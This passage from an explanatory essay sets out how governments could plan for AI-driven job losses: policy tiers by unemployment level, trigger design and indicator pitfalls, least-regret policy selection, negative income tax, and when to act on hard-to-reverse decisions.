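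The calculation also assumes that *p* is fixed, although governments can change it. Faster permits for data centres would raise it, and the Sanders–Casar ban would lower it if other countries followed. Published forecasts are little help in choosing a value for *p*, because most of them estimate when AI will gain certain abilities rather than when employment will collapse. Planners therefore need methods that work even when they disagree about *p*.

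### Sorting policies by how bad things get

Planners can match policies to levels of disruption. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) grouped nine policy ideas, most from outside economists and policy experts, into those suited to nearly all scenarios, to moderate scenarios and to fast-moving ones. Anthropic's June 2026 framework replaced those labels with unemployment rates.

| US unemployment | Aim | Examples |
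|---|---|---|
| Any level | See disruption coming and be able to respond | Better statistics on AI and jobs, a small government unit to interpret them, faster benefit systems |
| About 5% | Help people change jobs and own capital | Capital accounts, wage insurance, easier entry to licensed occupations, tax credits for firms that redeploy staff |
| About 10% | Support people through long job searches | Longer unemployment insurance, payments to people whose benefits have run out, rules on how fast firms displace workers |
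| Above historical peaks | Replace income for a large share of workers | Benefits that converge on a common floor, more public jobs in care and education, possibly UBI and new taxes |

A sceptic would regret little in the first two rows. One exception is faster approval of data centres and power lines, which Anthropic put under "nearly all scenarios" in 2025. Power lines would stay useful if AI disappointed, but half-empty data centres might not, and people who want to delay superintelligence would oppose both. Anthropic also needs the data centres for its own business.

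Timing matters as well as severity, because some policies take much longer to work than others. The capital accounts therefore belong to the mildest level, although Anthropic acknowledges that they would do nothing for someone who lost a job soon after opening one.

A programme can also be the wrong size for the level of disruption it is meant to address. One proposal in the 2025 collection would help workers displaced by automation, starting at about $700 million a year, roughly what the US spent on workers displaced by trade. If AI put 3 million people out of work, as in two of Dynan and colleagues' budget scenarios, that would be about $233 per person a year. The proposal allows for expansion, and its designers suggest taxing the AI revenues of very large companies to pay for it.

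Policymakers also can't tell from an unemployment rate whether the jobs will come back. If a 10% rate is temporary, paying firms to keep their staff preserves skills that the firms will soon need again. If the jobs are gone permanently, the same payments keep people in work that won't last and keep weak firms in business. Anthropic warns that such measures could strengthen the link between income and employment when society needs to weaken it, and expects some of them to be phased out if disruption becomes severe.

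The highest level is the vaguest because Anthropic doesn't specify which peak in US unemployment it means. Unemployment peaked at 14.8% in April 2020 and at about 25% in the 1930s, a difference of about 17 million workers. Anthropic's recommendations assume the spread of AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year, so they don't cover everything superintelligence might do. The company concedes that AI may make some of the recommendations inadequate before governments can implement them.

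### Choosing a trigger

Governments can write their response to disruption into law in advance, with a trigger that puts it into effect only if the disruption occurs. OpenAI, for example, wants unemployment benefits and cash support to expand when disruption passes a set threshold and shrink again when conditions improve. Legislators who disagree about superintelligence can vote for the same law, because those who expect no disruption also expect it to cost nothing.

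The United States has had a trigger of this kind since 1970. Its Extended Benefits programme adds weeks of unemployment insurance in states with high unemployment, but Anthropic notes that the triggers can fire late and unevenly. One reason is that the rules require unemployment to be rising as well as high. Under an optional version, a state's three-month average unemployment rate must be at least 6.5% and at least a tenth higher than in the same months of one of the previous two years. If displacement by AI raised unemployment from 4% to 8% and kept it there, the extra weeks would stop in the third year, because the rate would no longer be higher than in either of the previous two years.

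No single indicator avoids all of these problems.

| Indicator | When US figures appear | What it can miss | Who could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims for unemployment benefits | Within a week | Graduates who never find a first job | States that make claiming harder |
| Unemployment rate | About three weeks after the monthly survey | People who stop looking; pay cuts | Officials who change the definition or the survey |
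| Average hourly pay | Monthly | Changes in who still has a job | No single employer |
| Labour share of income | One to two months after each quarter | Whether pay is rising or falling | Companies that shift profits between countries |
| Layoffs that employers attribute to AI | When employers report them | Vacancies that employers never fill | The employers themselves |

Anthropic prefers the unemployment rate as the main trigger because it is familiar and published regularly, but it also wants governments to watch wages, participation and the labour share. Participation matters because the unemployment rate counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work. In a workforce of 100 people with 5 unemployed, if 10 more lose their jobs and 6 of those stop looking, the official rate is 9 out of 94, or 9.6%. A trigger set at 10% would not fire, although 15 of the original 100 have no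 job.

Wages may also be a better early indicator of AI's impact than unemployment. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models how AI changes an economy of competing organisations. Imas concludes from this work that AI's impact will probably appear in wages before employment. The model also gives a reason to watch how well AI agents coordinate with each other, which may matter more to the visible transformation of the economy than their skill at individual tasks. Most benchmarks don't measure this coordination.

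A trigger based on average wages can also misfire. Average hourly pay in the United States rose by 4.7% in the single month of April 2020 because so many low-paid people had lost their jobs. Under a law that relied on that average, the month would have counted as a boom. Tracking the same people's pay over time, including those whose pay has dropped to zero, would avoid this mistake but take longer.

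Employers can most easily manipulate a law's trigger when it depends on the reasons they give for dismissing people. They will attribute layoffs to restructuring if AI layoffs are taxed, and to AI if AI layoffs are subsidized. National surveys are much harder for a company to influence, but governments run them. Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. Two months later, a government shutdown stopped the household survey, and the US never published an unemployment rate for October. A law triggered by survey data needs a second indicator for months when the data is missing.

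A programme triggered by the unemployment rate also needs different thresholds for starting and stopping. The monthly rate has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, so a programme that starts and stops at exactly 7% could switch on and off by chance. Starting at 7% and stopping only below 6% would prevent this.

### Policies that hold up across scenarios

Another method, which Dynan and colleagues also favour, is to look for policies that do reasonably well whatever happens. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* is the main attempt to do this systematically for AGI. It uses an automated multi-agent system to assess 24 labour, welfare and tax policies across a range of disruption, from a mild shock in which people have trouble moving between jobs to a theoretical limit in which nobody's labour is needed. The paper recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built on a negative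 income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

In the shorter essay titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate 11 policies by how much each would protect people's welfare, how much democratic power it would give them, how feasible it is and how well it would hold up across scenarios. These standards can conflict. A negative income tax, for example, does well on welfare but leaves private owners in control of the capital. A policy that scores 9 for welfare and 3 for feasibility has the same total as one that scores 6 for both, so the choice between them depends on which standard the evaluator considers more important.

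In decision theory, regret is the difference between what a choice cost and what the best choice would have cost in the same circumstances. In the example of the prepared country, doing nothing carries no regret if jobs hold up. If jobs collapse, its regret is 240 billion, because doing nothing costs 400 billion and the early programme would have cost 160 billion. The largest possible regret is 45 billion for the standby plan and 60 billion for the early programme. A planner who wants to minimise the largest possible regret therefore chooses the standby plan, without needing to estimate the probability that jobs will collapse.

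But the planner must still choose which scenarios to include. Suppose the planner adds a more extreme collapse, in which doing nothing would cost 4,000 billion, the standby plan 3,000 billion and the early programme 1,500 billion. The standby plan's largest regret rises to 1,500 billion, while the early programme's stays at 60 billion, so the planner chooses the early programme. Because this method doesn't use probabilities, a scenario without labour can determine the ranking even if it has almost no chance of happening.

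A negative income tax is a good candidate for a durable policy because its payments grow automatically as earnings fall, without a national trigger. If 5 adults in 100 have no earnings and the others earn too much to qualify, a guarantee of $12,000 costs $60,000. If 60 have no earnings, it costs $720,000, twelve times as much, while wage tax revenue is collapsing. The policy will therefore last only if the taxes that fund it hold up. Also, if the government calculates payments from annual tax returns, someone who loses a job in March may wait until the following year for any money.

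Automated evaluation lets researchers apply the same questions to dozens of policies in many scenarios, which would be too much work for a panel of experts. Its main weakness is that agents built on the same language model share its training and errors, so agreement among twenty of them may be little more informative than one opinion. Nobody can check their judgments about an economy without labour against experience, though human experts have that problem too. Google would also pay some of the taxes being evaluated, which is a good reason for people outside the company to repeat the exercise with different models and weights.

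### Decisions that may not wait

Standby plans and triggers work only if a government can act later. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that it won't always be able to. If AI speeds up research enough to fit a century of technological progress into a few years, governments will face hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, on subjects such as new weapons, the ownership of resources in space and the rights of digital minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some of these problems will arrive before superintelligence can help with them, and that some opportunities to deal with them will close early. This is their reply to people who expect superintelligence and would leave the problems to it.

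Countries have more reason to agree to share the gains from AI before they know which of them will win. Suppose three countries are equally likely to host the company that wins the AI race, and the prize is 900. Each can take a one-in-three chance of 900 or sign a treaty that guarantees everyone 300. A cautious government would choose the guarantee. Once the winner is known, the treaty would cost the winning country 600, so it would have no reason to sign.

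The window for such a treaty may already be partly closed. If one country has an 80% chance of winning, it expects 720 without a treaty and won't accept 300. It might accept a guaranteed 700, which would leave 100 for each of the others. As its lead grows, the others can expect even less. The United States leads today and has already rejected a much more modest agreement on taxing multinationals.

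David Gamage, a tax expert whose proposals Anthropic included in its 2025 collection, wants governments to close corporate tax loopholes before AI strains their budgets. Gamage argues that those that wait will face "resource constraints when flexibility is most needed". The reform would raise money even if superintelligence never came, so it doesn't depend on the argument about windows.

The case against early action is that rules tend to outlast the reasons for them. During the Second World War, the US government limited wages, so employers competed for workers by offering health insurance. Congress wrote the tax exemption for this insurance into law in 1954, and about half of Americans still get their insurance through an employer. In an economy with few jobs, millions of them would lose it along with their pay. Nobody in 1942 was planning for that, and today's guesses about superintelligence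 may also look odd by 2060, when rules based on them could still be in force.

How early to act therefore depends on how long a policy takes to work and how hard it would be to undo.

| Decision | Time needed before it works | How hard to undo | Reasonable start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modernise benefit payments | Several years | Easy | Now |
| Test support programmes in trials | Several years | Easy | Now |
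| Pass a law with a trigger | Months | Fairly easy | Now, with regular reviews |
| Build a wealth fund or capital accounts | Decades | Harder as more people own a share | Now, on a small scale |
| Agree to share gains between countries | Years | Hard | Negotiate before the winner is clear |
| Replace most wage taxes | Years | Hard | Prepare now, adopt if wages fall |
| Pay everyone a large UBI | Months, once payment systems exist | Very hard, because people come to depend on it | Only after serious disruption |

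Some low-cost steps have begun. For example, Anthropic has committed $200 million to research that includes large trials of economic policies, but a three-year trial would end after the earliest forecast dates for AI that can do all office work.

Legislators often try to limit the risk of lock-in by giving a law an expiry date, but the law expires only if later legislators don't renew it. Congress set most of its 2017 personal income tax cuts to expire at the end of 2025, then made most of them permanent in July 2025. An expiry date can also end a programme that works, as happened with wage insurance for workers displaced by trade.
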